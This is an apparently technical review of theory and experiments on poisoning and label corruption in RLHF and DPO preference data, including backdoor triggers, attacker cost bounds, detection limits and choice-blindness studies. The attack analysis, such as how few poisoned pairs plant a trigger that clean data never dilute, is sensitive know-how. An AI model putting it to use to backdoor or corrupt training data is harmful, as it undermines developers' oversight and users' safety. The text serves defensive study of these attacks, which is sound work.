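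The two terms of the general bound are equal at n = d/ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this is 100,000 pairs, close to the 86,000 comparisons in the first round of Anthropic's dataset. The corresponding figure for the best estimator of a Gaussian mean was 10 million. If the bound reflects real behaviour, adding data with a fixed share of corrupted pairs could stop helping at dataset sizes that developers already use.

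With a fixed number m of corrupted labels, the contamination term becomes √(m/n)/γ and shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. A hundred times more clean pairs reduce both terms tenfold. Under uniform coverage, the same increase reduces the contamination term a hundredfold.

### From wrong rewards to a worse language model

Errors in the reward matter to a developer only if they change the language model's answers. Zhou, Wu and Orabona therefore also bound the loss in average true reward, where their results for RLHF and DPO differ.

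In their version of RLHF, the developer allows for uncertainty by scoring each candidate policy, meaning each way of answering prompts, with the least favourable reward weights that fit the data reasonably well. A policy therefore scores poorly if the data barely cover its answers. The resulting guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of one good policy, which serves as the comparison.

DPO has no pessimistic calculation, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce. Other researchers have shown that standard DPO cannot avoid this requirement. In this analysis, DPO is therefore more vulnerable to an adversary, especially where the data are thin. But most RLHF systems also omit the pessimistic calculation, so the better guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

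### What the rDPO loss corrects

The loss function that Zhou, Wu and Orabona analyse is equivalent to rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024 for labels that flip at random at a known rate q. If a label is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the method replaces it with

(label − q)/(1 − 2q).

At q = 0.1, the correction changes a label of 1 to 1.125 and a label of 0 to −0.125. If A's honest win rate is 0.75, random flips lower it to 0.70, and the corrected labels average (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.75 again. Each label is still noisy, but the noise no longer biases the fit. Zhou, Wu and Orabona prove that the bound on the loss in reward then shrinks as 1/√n, compared with 1/n^(1/4) in the earlier analysis. A hundred times more data reduces the new bound tenfold and the old one about threefold.

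rDPO's correction does not remove the bias that an adversary causes, because the adversary's flips have no single known rate, so the contamination term stays in the bound. With q = 0, rDPO is ordinary DPO, so under the linear assumptions the bounds above apply to ordinary training on the log-loss, without a special robust method.

Correcting for random noise can make an attack worse. Some systems protect raters' privacy by flipping each label with probability q before storing it, and training then corrects for the flips by dividing by 1 − 2q. If the adversary corrupts labels after the flips, this division also enlarges the corrupted labels, and the contamination term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). The term does not grow if the adversary acts before the flips.

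Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested this with GPT2-large, a small language model, on 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial choices, with 10% of the labels corrupted. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. With a random flip rate of about 38%, the trained model won 64% of comparisons when the corruption came before the random flips and 59% when it came after. With a flip rate of about 27%, it won 70% and 65%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. The direction fits the theory, but the experiment corrupted labels at random and used only one dataset size, so it does not test how the effect of a targeted attack changes with n.

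### When the adversary also changes the answers

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the adversary to alter answers as well as labels. They call this Huber contamination, but their definition matches strong contamination. They also cover tasks with several steps, whereas a single answer from a language model corresponds to a task with one step.

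Their method first uses a filter like the one described for Gaussian data to find pairs with suspicious features. It then fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the weights and the subset containing a share 1−ε of the pairs that together give the highest likelihood. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs that are most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those pairs, until the fit barely improves.

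Trimming removes votes that disagree with the majority, whether they are hostile or honest. In the one-pair example, suppose that A's honest win rate is 0.75 and that an adversary with 5% of the votes always chooses B, which lowers A's observed rate to 0.7125. The votes that fit worst are those for B, and removing 5% of all votes from that group brings A's share back to 0.7125/0.95 = 0.75. Without an adversary, the same trimming raises A's share from the true 0.75 to 0.79, and if the adversary votes for A, it gives 0.80. Trimming also cannot restore a majority that the adversary has already reversed.

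Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the loss in reward for the whole procedure, each under a different assumption about coverage. With uniform coverage, they describe the loss as order ε^(1−o(1)), which behaves almost like ε when ε is extremely small. The full expression is ε·e^(√log(1/ε)), which is about 0.09 at ε = 1%, much closer to √ε (0.1) than to ε (0.01). The bound is of order ε^(1/4) under a weaker assumption and of order √ε under a third.

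Zhou, Wu and Orabona found an error in an earlier version of the proof for uniform coverage. One inequality pointed the wrong way, and correcting it introduces the factor 1/γ. The theorem in the revised version of July 2026 contains an exponential factor, e^(2L), where L bounds the length of the features, whereas 1/γ depends on the range of the rewards. The paper's summary table of rates omits the exponential factor, so the dependence on ε looks milder there than in the theorem.

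Some of the guarantees also require very large datasets. The general theorem behind the ε^(1/4) result assumes at least d⁵/ε³ pairs for a one-step task, ignoring constants. With ten features (d = 10) and ε = 1%, this is 100 billion pairs. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations in a grid world and left fine-tuning large language models to future work.

### Beyond linear rewards

Neural networks do not have a fixed list of known features. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, prove a result that covers more general sets of policies, but only for corrupted labels. Their method modifies χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, by replacing the log-loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label.

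This squared loss never exceeds 1, whereas the log-loss for a wrong label on a pair with a margin of 10 is about 10. When the model scores one answer higher by a margin of 3, a flipped label under the log-loss has almost twice as much influence on the margin as a label on an undecided pair. Under the squared loss, it has about a third as much. However, for a single pair compared many times, both losses recover the observed win rate, so the squared loss gives no protection. It can help only when what the model learns from one pair affects its predictions on others.

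For a finite set Π of possible policies, the loss in reward is at most of order

e^(2R)·√C·(√(log|Π|/n) + √ε),

leaving out a factor that depends on the range of implicit rewards. Here R is the largest possible reward and C measures coverage. If a good policy always gives an answer that the starting model would choose one time in ten, C is 10. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, so this guarantee also weakens quickly when preferences are clear.

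In this bound, the size of the policy set affects only the sampling term. If a larger model amounts to a larger set of policies and everything else stays the same, it needs more data, but its contamination term does not grow. A second theorem covers preferences that no reward can represent, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its contamination term is √(ε log|Π|), which does grow with the policy set. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not establish what happens when a developer trains a larger network.

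*Square χPO* conjectures that the dependence on √ε can improve to ε. In its model, every label has the same probability ε of coming from the adversary, whatever the prompt, so the win rate for any pair can shift by at most ε. This argument fails if an annotator can choose which prompts to label, because the annotator can then concentrate the bad labels on one topic.

The table compares how the contamination terms depend on ε. It leaves out all other factors, which can be far larger.

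| Source | What the adversary changes | Coverage assumption | Dependence on ε | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Labels | Relative to the policies compared | √ε | 0.10 |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona | Labels | Uniform | ε | 0.01 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and answers | Uniform | ε·e^(√log(1/ε)) | 0.09 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and answers | Relative to one policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
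| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and answers | Generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 |
| *Square χPO* | Labels, at the same rate for every pair | Relative to one policy | √ε | 0.10 |

### When the model chooses what to ask next

The results so far assume a dataset collected before training. In online RLHF, the learner collects one comparison at a time and uses what it has learned to decide what to try next. Theorists measure its regret, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy.

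*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyses a risk-averse learner that faces at most C flipped labels in K comparisons. Its regret bound is the sum of a clean-data term proportional to √K and a corruption term proportional to C. The average regret per comparison is therefore of order 1/√K + C/K, ignoring other factors. As K grows, C/K shrinks quickly towards zero if C is fixed, but stays constant if C is a fixed share of K, as it does for a finished dataset.

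This guarantee depends on how the learner weights its data. Ni and Lai's algorithm weights comparisons according to the uncertainty in its reward estimates. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a lower bound for a standard learner that weights all comparisons equally. In the worst case, a total corruption of ω causes regret of order ω√K, up to a maximum of order K. Ignoring constants, a total corruption of 1,000 reaches that maximum over a million comparisons, an average of only 0.001 per comparison. If total corruption is fixed, its contribution to average regret still falls as K grows, but like 1/√K instead of 1/K.

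### How many pairs an attacker needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* analyses how many pairs an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. It makes generous assumptions about the attacker, who knows the clean data and the training method and can write a pair with any feature difference. The learner minimises the sum of the losses on all pairs plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights.

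For RLHF, the attacker picks reward weights that make the target policy best, then adds identical pairs until training produces those weights. The clean data and the penalty can pull the fit away from them, and each added pair can offset a fixed amount of that pull, at most about 0.28 in the paper's units. If the clean data already favour the target policy, the attacker needs no pairs. With no clean data and λ = 1, imposing weights of length 3 takes at most 33 pairs (9/0.28, rounded up).

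Clean data can greatly increase the number of pairs an attacker needs to add. For single-answer tasks, the paper's upper bound grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs. With 100,000 clean pairs and the same target weights, it allows for about 2.2 million added pairs, or 96% of the combined dataset. The bound is therefore too loose to show how many pairs a real attack would need, and it does not show that an attacker must supply a constant share.

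For DPO without clean data, the paper's upper and lower bounds match. The number of poisoned pairs the attacker needs grows with the squared distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the starting model. At a distance of 10 and λ = 1, the attacker needs about 360 pairs to hit the target almost exactly. With clean data, the upper bound grows with the number of clean pairs, but the lower bound in this example is 360 minus that number. With more than 360 clean pairs, the lower bound is negative, so it no longer shows that the attacker needs any poisoned pairs.

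This limits the paper's comparison of the two methods, which concludes that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target policy moves further from the starting model. The argument relies on the lower bound for DPO, so it requires either a small clean dataset or a very distant target. The paper calls this condition mild, but with 100,000 clean pairs and λ = 1, the distance would have to exceed about 167.

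Clean data do not counteract poisoned pairs on a feature that never varies in the clean data, such as one tied to a trigger that honest prompts never contain. In the linear RLHF model, only the penalty then limits the feature's weight. With λ = 1, an attacker needs at most 33 poisoned pairs to give such a feature a weight of 3, whether the developer has a thousand clean pairs or a billion.

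## Theory of model capacity and hidden triggers

In the linear model, honest data do not counteract a trigger that never appears in them. Real networks are more flexible, which affects both how easily they learn a planted rule and how well they learn the true one. Theorists have studied these effects in classifiers, which assign a label to a single input. None of the results below is a theorem about preference pairs.

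### The local share of poison

A backdoor can work every time without noticeably raising the average error, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. Rarity also helps the adversary during training. If an adversary relabels a share ε of all pairs, all within a group of prompts that makes up a share s of the dataset, the poisoned share of that group is ε/s, up to 100%. For example, relabeling 1% of all pairs can poison 50% of the labels on a topic that makes up 2% of the data. Adding new pairs instead gives a somewhat lower local share, because the additions make the topic larger.

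| Share of honest pairs on the targeted prompts | Local poisoned share after relabelling 1% of all pairs | Local poisoned share if added pairs make up 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 91% |
| 0% (a new trigger) | No pairs to relabel | 100% |

These local shares stay the same if the dataset grows at a fixed ε. If the number of poisoned pairs is fixed instead, adding honest pairs can greatly reduce the local share on an ordinary topic. With 100 poisoned pairs and 9,900 honest ones, 2% of which concern the topic, the local share is 34%. With 999,900 honest pairs, it is 0.5%.

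With a new trigger, the local share of poisoned pairs is 100% in both datasets, which is beyond the breakdown point of any method that relies on an honest majority. The model can then resist only by generalising, treating a prompt with the trigger like the same prompt without it.

### Spare capacity as a condition for backdoors

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyses when an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. In its setting, a learner sorts inputs into two classes, and some rule available to the learner labels every clean input correctly. The attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger that does not change the correct label, and gives them the wrong label. The learner then picks a rule that makes as few training errors as possible. The attack succeeds if this rule stays accurate on clean inputs but mislabels nearly all inputs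 with the trigger.

Whether an attacker can plant a hidden trigger depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, each with probability zero in the clean data, to which the learner can attach any combination of labels while leaving its answers on clean data unchanged. If the capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no attack can succeed without changing those answers. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and with a capacity of k the attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

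The number of poisoned examples needed to guarantee that a model learns the backdoor does not depend on the number of clean ones. It is of order V/η, plus a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Here η is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. V is the largest number of inputs to which the available rules can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For a linear rule with no constant term, it equals the number of features. With V = 100 and η = 10%, about 1,000 poisoned examples are enough, ignoring constants, whether the clean dataset has ten thousand examples or ten billion.

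Three of Manoj and Blum's examples show where spare capacity comes from:

- A linear classifier has 1,000 features, but the clean data vary along only 900 directions. Its capacity is at least 100, because the weights along the unused directions can change without affecting any clean input. If there are far more unused directions than used ones, even a randomly chosen trigger works, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like.
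- The clean data fill a solid region, and the learner may use only flat boundaries through the origin. The capacity is zero, because any shift of the boundary changes the answer on some clean inputs.
- The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule switches its answer s times along the line. A learner that allows more switches can plant a wrong answer at a single point by switching just before it and back just after. Each planted answer uses up two spare switches.

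By this result, extra parameters can make a backdoor possible by raising a model's capacity from zero to one. Beyond that threshold, they make room for more triggers, but the theorem does not imply that any one trigger takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. The number of poisoned examples that the theorem gives as sufficient even rises with V, though this is an upper bound and a real attack may need far fewer. Language models of every size that developers now tune can probably tell whether a prompt contains a given word, so they are likely past the threshold already.

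Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so a feature that records only whether the trigger is present has the same value for both and cancels out of the margin. To reverse a preference, the model needs a feature that combines the trigger with the type of answer, such as "harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger". A reward model that could not represent such a combination could not learn this backdoor, however many other features it had.

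The theorem also assumes noise-free labels and a learner that fits every training example if it can. Honest preference labels contradict one another, and developers often stop training before the model has fitted them all. Keeping a model from fitting every example can expose an attack. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that must separate the two classes by a gap as wide as the clean data allow. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than that gap and the training set contains enough poison, no linear rule can meet this requirement on every example, and the developer sees training errors that clean data would not produce.

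### The best possible defence against a targeted attack

A learner that fits all its training data is easy to poison. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how well the best possible learner could do. Their adversary sees the training data and the test input, then replaces up to a share ε of the training examples. If the labels are noise-free, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order V·ε, where V is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. This holds for every dataset of at least 1/ε examples.

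The learner that achieves this works by voting:

1. Split the n examples into about 7εn groups of about 1/(7ε) examples each.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Return the majority answer.

The adversary can alter only εn examples, so it can affect at most about one group in seven. A larger dataset with the same ε produces more groups, but not larger ones. Each model still trains on about 14 examples at ε = 1% and about 1,400 at ε = 0.01%. A model trained on k clean examples has an error of up to about V/k, which gives a total error of order V·ε however large n becomes.

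A simple case shows why no method can remove the factor V. Suppose the data contain V rare inputs with unrelated labels, each making up a share ε of the examples. An adversary who knows which of these inputs will be tested can overwrite all its examples, so the learner has to guess its label. Together the rare inputs make up a share Vε of all tests, so the error is about half of that. But the adversary needs a different poisoned dataset for each input. Vε therefore measures the share of test inputs that are open to a targeted attack, which can be far larger than the share a single poisoned model would get wrong.

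If the number of poisoned examples m is fixed, the error bound becomes V·m/n, so a hundred times more data makes it a hundred times smaller. Hanneke and colleagues credit Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody with showing in 2021 that the error can go to zero whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than n. These results don't contradict Manoj and Blum, because they assume that the test input comes from the clean distribution. They therefore don't cover a prompt containing a trigger that honest users never type.

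Preference labels are noisy, which makes the problem harder. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that with noisy labels, the lowest achievable excess error (the error above that of the best available rule) is of order √(Vε), up to logarithmic factors. For V = 1 and ε = 1%, this is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for noise-free labels.

Their proof uses the local share. If V coins, each with its own bias, appear equally often in the data, an adversary who knows which coin will be tested can corrupt only that coin's tosses and control a share Vε of them. With 50 coins and ε = 1%, this is 50%, the same as for the topic that makes up 2% of the pairs. Coins close to even are the hardest, because an adversary who knows the test result can tip a narrow majority the wrong way by changing a few tosses. The learner has to randomise its answers near a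 tie to limit the damage.

When the poisoned share is fixed, adding data does not remove this error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the adversary can force an error of this order at infinitely many dataset sizes. If the number of poisoned examples, m, is fixed instead, the error falls as √(Vm/n), where n is the dataset size, so a hundred times more data reduces it only tenfold.

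### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

VC dimension describes the hardest problem a class of rules could face, whereas Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, relate robustness to the difficulty of the actual task. Let n₀ be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to answer a given input correctly. They conjecture that, with n training examples, no defence can tolerate more than about n/n₀ poisoned ones.

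Suppose a learner needs n₀ clean examples to learn a task. Once the poisoned share exceeds 1/n₀, a random sample of n₀ examples will typically contain at least one poisoned example, so the learner cannot count on a large enough clean sample. A developer can defend against poisoning by splitting the n examples in the dataset into n/n₀ groups, training a model on each and taking a vote. Each poisoned example spoils at most one group, so this defence tolerates on the order of n/n₀ poisoned examples.

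Ignoring constants, if a learner needs n₀ = 1,000 clean examples, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000. If it needs only 100 clean examples, the limit rises to about 1,000. As a share of the data, the limit is 1/n₀, regardless of dataset size.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks. In one, the inputs are already sorted into k groups, and the learner only has to match the groups to k names. In the other, it has to memorise unrelated labels one by one. They also tested the conjecture's practical implication with a voting defence on two image datasets. Training on altered copies of the images let the individual models reach the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and with a quarter to a third of the data on a set of traffic signs. The number of poisoned examples that the defence provably tolerated roughly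 doubled on the first dataset and more than tripled on the second.

The conjecture fits noisy labels less well. If honest raters prefer answer A 51% of the time, a majority vote needs about 4,000 labels to pick A with 90% reliability, so the conjecture would put the limit on poisoned labels at about 0.025%. But an adversary has to flip 1% of the labels to overturn that majority, so the conjecture underestimates how much poison a simple vote can withstand. The conjecture also concerns one chosen input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it can overstate the threat to overall accuracy, because poison made for one input may not work on another.

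### Why the results seem to disagree about larger models

The bound by Hanneke and colleagues gets worse as a class of models becomes more flexible, which suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, learners that need fewer examples tolerate more poisoning, and larger language models usually need fewer. But the two agree in the simplest case, where a model learns V unrelated labels. This takes on the order of V examples, so n₀ is about V, and both put the tolerable share of poisoned data at about 1/V.

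They disagree only if model size is used as a proxy for both V and n₀. V measures what a model could represent, including rules nobody would want to teach it, while n₀ depends on how quickly a learner finds the right rule for a particular task. Pre-training on large amounts of text can reduce n₀ even as extra parameters increase V. The lower bound of order V·ε comes from a distribution built to be hard for the whole class, and there is no reason to expect preference data to resemble it.

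The optimistic reading of the conjecture relies on a tolerance of poisoned pairs that requires a vote among many separately trained models, but developers normally train one model on all the pairs. Nothing prevents an efficient model trained this way from learning the planted rule as quickly as the true one.

| Result | Learner | Test input | Effect of flexibility or efficiency | Effect of 100 times more data at a fixed poisoned number |
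|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | Fits all the training data | Contains a trigger | Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible | No guaranteed protection |
| Hanneke and colleagues | Best possible, noise-free labels | Ordinary, known to the adversary | Error grows with V | Error falls 100-fold |
| Chornomaz and colleagues | Best possible, noisy labels | Ordinary, known to the adversary | Error grows with √V | Error falls 10-fold |
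| Wang and colleagues (conjecture) | Best possible | Ordinary, known to the adversary | Tolerance grows as n₀ falls | Tolerated number rises 100-fold |

Flexibility also makes it harder to catch a backdoor after training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can alter a finished model in any way. The trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then changes the model's answer on that input and on at most a small share of others. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is of order V, the VC dimension of the model class, times the share of changed inputs, up to the 50% expected from guessing. If the attacker changes one input in a billion, the failure rate is about 0.1% when V is a million, ignoring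 constants, but the defender may do little better than guess when V is a billion.

The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who could pick it freely could hide the backdoor completely. Detection is also harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect such backdoors in the class of all circuits of moderate size, a very broad class of programs.

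### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) relates the amount of poison to how conspicuous the trigger must be, which none of the theorems above does. It derives this relation from a model small enough to solve exactly. Seddik and Seddik wanted to explain the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as models and datasets grow.

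The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes some points from the positive class, shifts them all in the same direction and labels them negative. The trigger strength τ is the size of this shift divided by the natural spread of the data in that direction. At test time, the attacker applies the same shift to a positive input, hoping that the model will classify it as negative.

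The model is a single quadratic neuron, which gives an input x the score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and predicts the class from the sign. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's position along a direction u, which plays the role of a learned feature. Seddik and Seddik fit the model by least squares on unlimited data and compare two versions, both with a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.

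Without feature learning, β is zero and the model is linear. The poisoned points move the average of the negative class slightly towards the trigger, so the model gains a weight proportional to ετ in that direction. Adding the trigger to a test input moves it by τ and changes its score by an amount proportional to ετ². To keep the attack as successful when ε falls, the attacker has to increase τ in proportion to ε^(−1/2).

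**With feature learning**, u points along the trigger. Inputs with a large squared position in this direction tend to have negative labels, so least squares sets β in proportion to ετ². A triggered input has a squared position of about τ², so its score changes in proportion to ετ⁴. The required trigger strength then grows only as ε^(−1/4).

If the number of poisoned examples stays at 100 while the dataset grows from 10,000 to 1 million, ε falls from 1% to 0.01%. The next table applies the formulas for rare poison to a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and an attacker who wants a 90% success rate.

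| Version | Trigger strength at ε = 1% | Trigger strength at ε = 0.01% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feature learning | 17.7 | 177 | 10 times |
| With feature learning | 5.0 | 15.8 | 3.2 times |

Feature learning makes the attack much easier, but extra clean data still weaken it. If the trigger keeps its original strength, attack success falls from 90% to about 8% in both versions, barely above the 7% of positive inputs that a clean model misclassifies. At constant trigger strength, the attacker must poison a constant share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with n.

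Seddik and Seddik call their law the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant number of poison samples found by Souly and colleagues. The law gives a constant number only if the attacker also strengthens the trigger as the dataset grows.

Dilution occurs here because clean data vary along the trigger direction and so provide evidence about it. In Manoj and Blum's backdoors, the clean data do not vary in that direction. The two theories agree in this extreme case, since any visible shift is very large relative to a spread close to zero. A word that honest users almost never type is probably closer to this case than to a Gaussian cloud. In their commentary, Seddik and Seddik describe triggers as easier to plant where the data vary widely, but their formula implies the opposite.

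In both versions, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ε², so it does not reveal the attack. Both also have the same ceiling on attack success, about 98.5% in the example above, no matter how strong the trigger is.

The exact solution assumes that u already points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u with 5% of the data poisoned, its overlap with the trigger direction was 95% of the maximum at τ = 4 and 64% at τ = 16. Partial overlap is enough to make the attack easier. The learned feature becomes the attacker's best route once the overlap exceeds roughly 38% at ε = 1%, or 12% at ε = 0.01%. A random, frozen direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 3%.

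In experiments by Seddik and Seddik, the required trigger strength followed the two predicted slopes, both on purely synthetic data and on artificial points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same averages and spread as the images in three datasets. The poisoned share ranged from 0.5% to 18% of all data, so the experiments did not test the very small shares for which the theory predicts the largest difference.

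On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a weak trigger in 0.5% of the data succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. Clean accuracy was also higher with feature learning, at 97% versus 85%, so the two models differed in more than their response to the trigger. In a separate comparison that used the same neural network for both kinds of training, feature learning also reduced the trigger strength the attacker needed.

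Nothing in the formulas grows with the number of parameters, so by this argument a larger network is more vulnerable only if it learns features that a smaller one does not. It is also unclear how to measure the strength of a textual trigger, since a word is either in the prompt or not. The closest equivalent may be how far the trigger moves the model's internal representation of the prompt.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

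Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. An attacker may have less freedom at test time, when the trigger has to pass unnoticed. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the test trigger and varies only the training trigger. It studies linear classifiers on Gaussian clouds in which the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, as it often is in modern datasets.

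They find that attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then declines. For the squared loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

Aτ/(B + Cτ²),

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoned share. A weak training trigger leaves little trace. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a tiny weight is enough, and this tiny weight has little effect on the weaker trigger at test time. If the test trigger were as strong as the training trigger, its effect would be the weight times τ, or Aτ²/(B + Cτ²). This expression rises and levels off without a peak, in line with the ceiling that Seddik and Seddik found.

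The formula also applies when clean data dilute a fixed number of poisoned examples. For small ε, A and C are proportional to ε, so the best training strength scales as ε^(−1/2) and the resulting trigger weight as ε^(1/2). With 100 times more clean data and the other constants unchanged, the best training trigger is ten times stronger, but its weight falls to a tenth. An attacker who cannot strengthen the test trigger therefore loses influence.

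Clean accuracy increases with the strength of the training trigger. Strongly marked poison is easy to separate from honest data, so it distorts the rest of the model less. Flynn and colleagues show that this gain depends on the noise that remains when there are not many more examples than features, so an analysis that assumes unlimited data would not show it.

The same patterns appeared in ResNet-18, a highly nonlinear image network. Flynn and colleagues trained it on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned and a two-by-two-pixel patch as the trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success peaked at a moderate training strength and then fell, while clean accuracy rose. When they varied the trigger's direction, the attack worked best where the clean images varied least. This agrees with their proof that, under squared loss, the direction of lowest variance is the most damaging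 because the clean data provide the least evidence against the planted rule.

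## Experiments with flipped labels and no trigger

Most experimenters who flip labels without a trigger flip them at random, which is the mildest version of the attack. A few have also tested an adversary who chooses which labels to flip.

### Why random flips do limited harm

In the calculation for a single pair, random flips at rate q multiply the better answer's lead over an even split by 1 − 2q. This factor is positive whenever q is below 50%, so random flips below that rate never reverse a majority. With 30% of labels flipped, a win rate of 95% falls to 68% and a win rate of 55% falls to 52%. The corresponding margins fall from 2.9 to 0.75 and from 0.20 to 0.08, so clear preferences lose a somewhat larger share of their margin than weak ones.

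Shrinkage by itself does little harm. If every reward falls to 40% of its true size, the ranking of answers stays the same, and in RLHF the developer can cut the penalty β to 40% of its original value and get the same language model. But smaller margins are harder to tell from chance. The number of labels needed to detect them grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2q)², so a developer needs 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times as many at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%. More data at the same flip rate can therefore recover the right order of answers, but not the original size of the margins.

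*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this for DPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. In its model, prompts form two clusters that call for opposite answers, and each label flips independently. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error stays close to zero for any flip rate below one half minus a term of order √(log n/n). The tolerable rate approaches 50% as the dataset size n grows. If the clusters overlap, the same robustness requires far more data. Im and Li expect a weaker guarantee if someone arranges the errors in the worst possible way.

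They also fine-tuned language models on statements from Anthropic's model evaluations, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" than on statements about desire to remove safety precautions. The models' internal representations separated the first set more clearly into statements to accept and statements to reject. Of the three models compared, Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, and the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model was the most robust. On the safety statements, the distance between the statements to accept and those to reject was 3.3, 5.1 and 7.2 respectively. The two 8B models have the same number of parameters, so separation explains the ranking better than size does.

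### The choice-blindness study

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people notice a swapped preference and how swapped labels affect a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On four trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

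Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. For 42 of the 182 missed swaps, the written justification drew on the content of the swapped-in answer. For 69, it still matched the answer the participant had originally picked, so some memory of the choice survived. The other 71 justifications were too vague to trace to either answer.

The justification page showed only one answer, which made the swap easier to miss than if both had been visible. The participants had also already made their choice, so missing a swap does not by itself mean they would label a pair wrongly. The result suggests that annotators would catch few poisoned labels if a developer asked them to review their own work.

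Language models used in place of people had a different weakness. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine corrected the mistake almost every time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. When Wu instead named the model's choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the median model switched to it 91% of the time.

In the reward-model experiment, Wu randomly swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. According to a fitted curve, the average margin on unaltered test pairs halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks the same way as the label, changed much less. The accuracy and reordering figures below are for DeBERTa.

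| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model | Correlation between answer length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

At a swap rate of 10%, about 11% of test pairs changed order but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some reordering would probably occur between any two training runs, but a developer who watches only accuracy would miss all of it. Statistical tests can detect the change, but they require a clean model for comparison, and a developer who had one would have little reason to use the poisoned model.

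The models relied more on answer length as the noise increased. Wu's main comparison, a rise in correlation from 0.16 to 0.39, sets a Pearson correlation against a rank correlation measured at a swap rate of 50%. The Pearson correlation peaks at 0.29 and then falls, as the table shows. The rank correlation of 0.39 still means a model trained on pure noise tends to order answers by length. Labels swapped half the time carry no information about length, so this tendency must come from the model's starting point or from chance during training.

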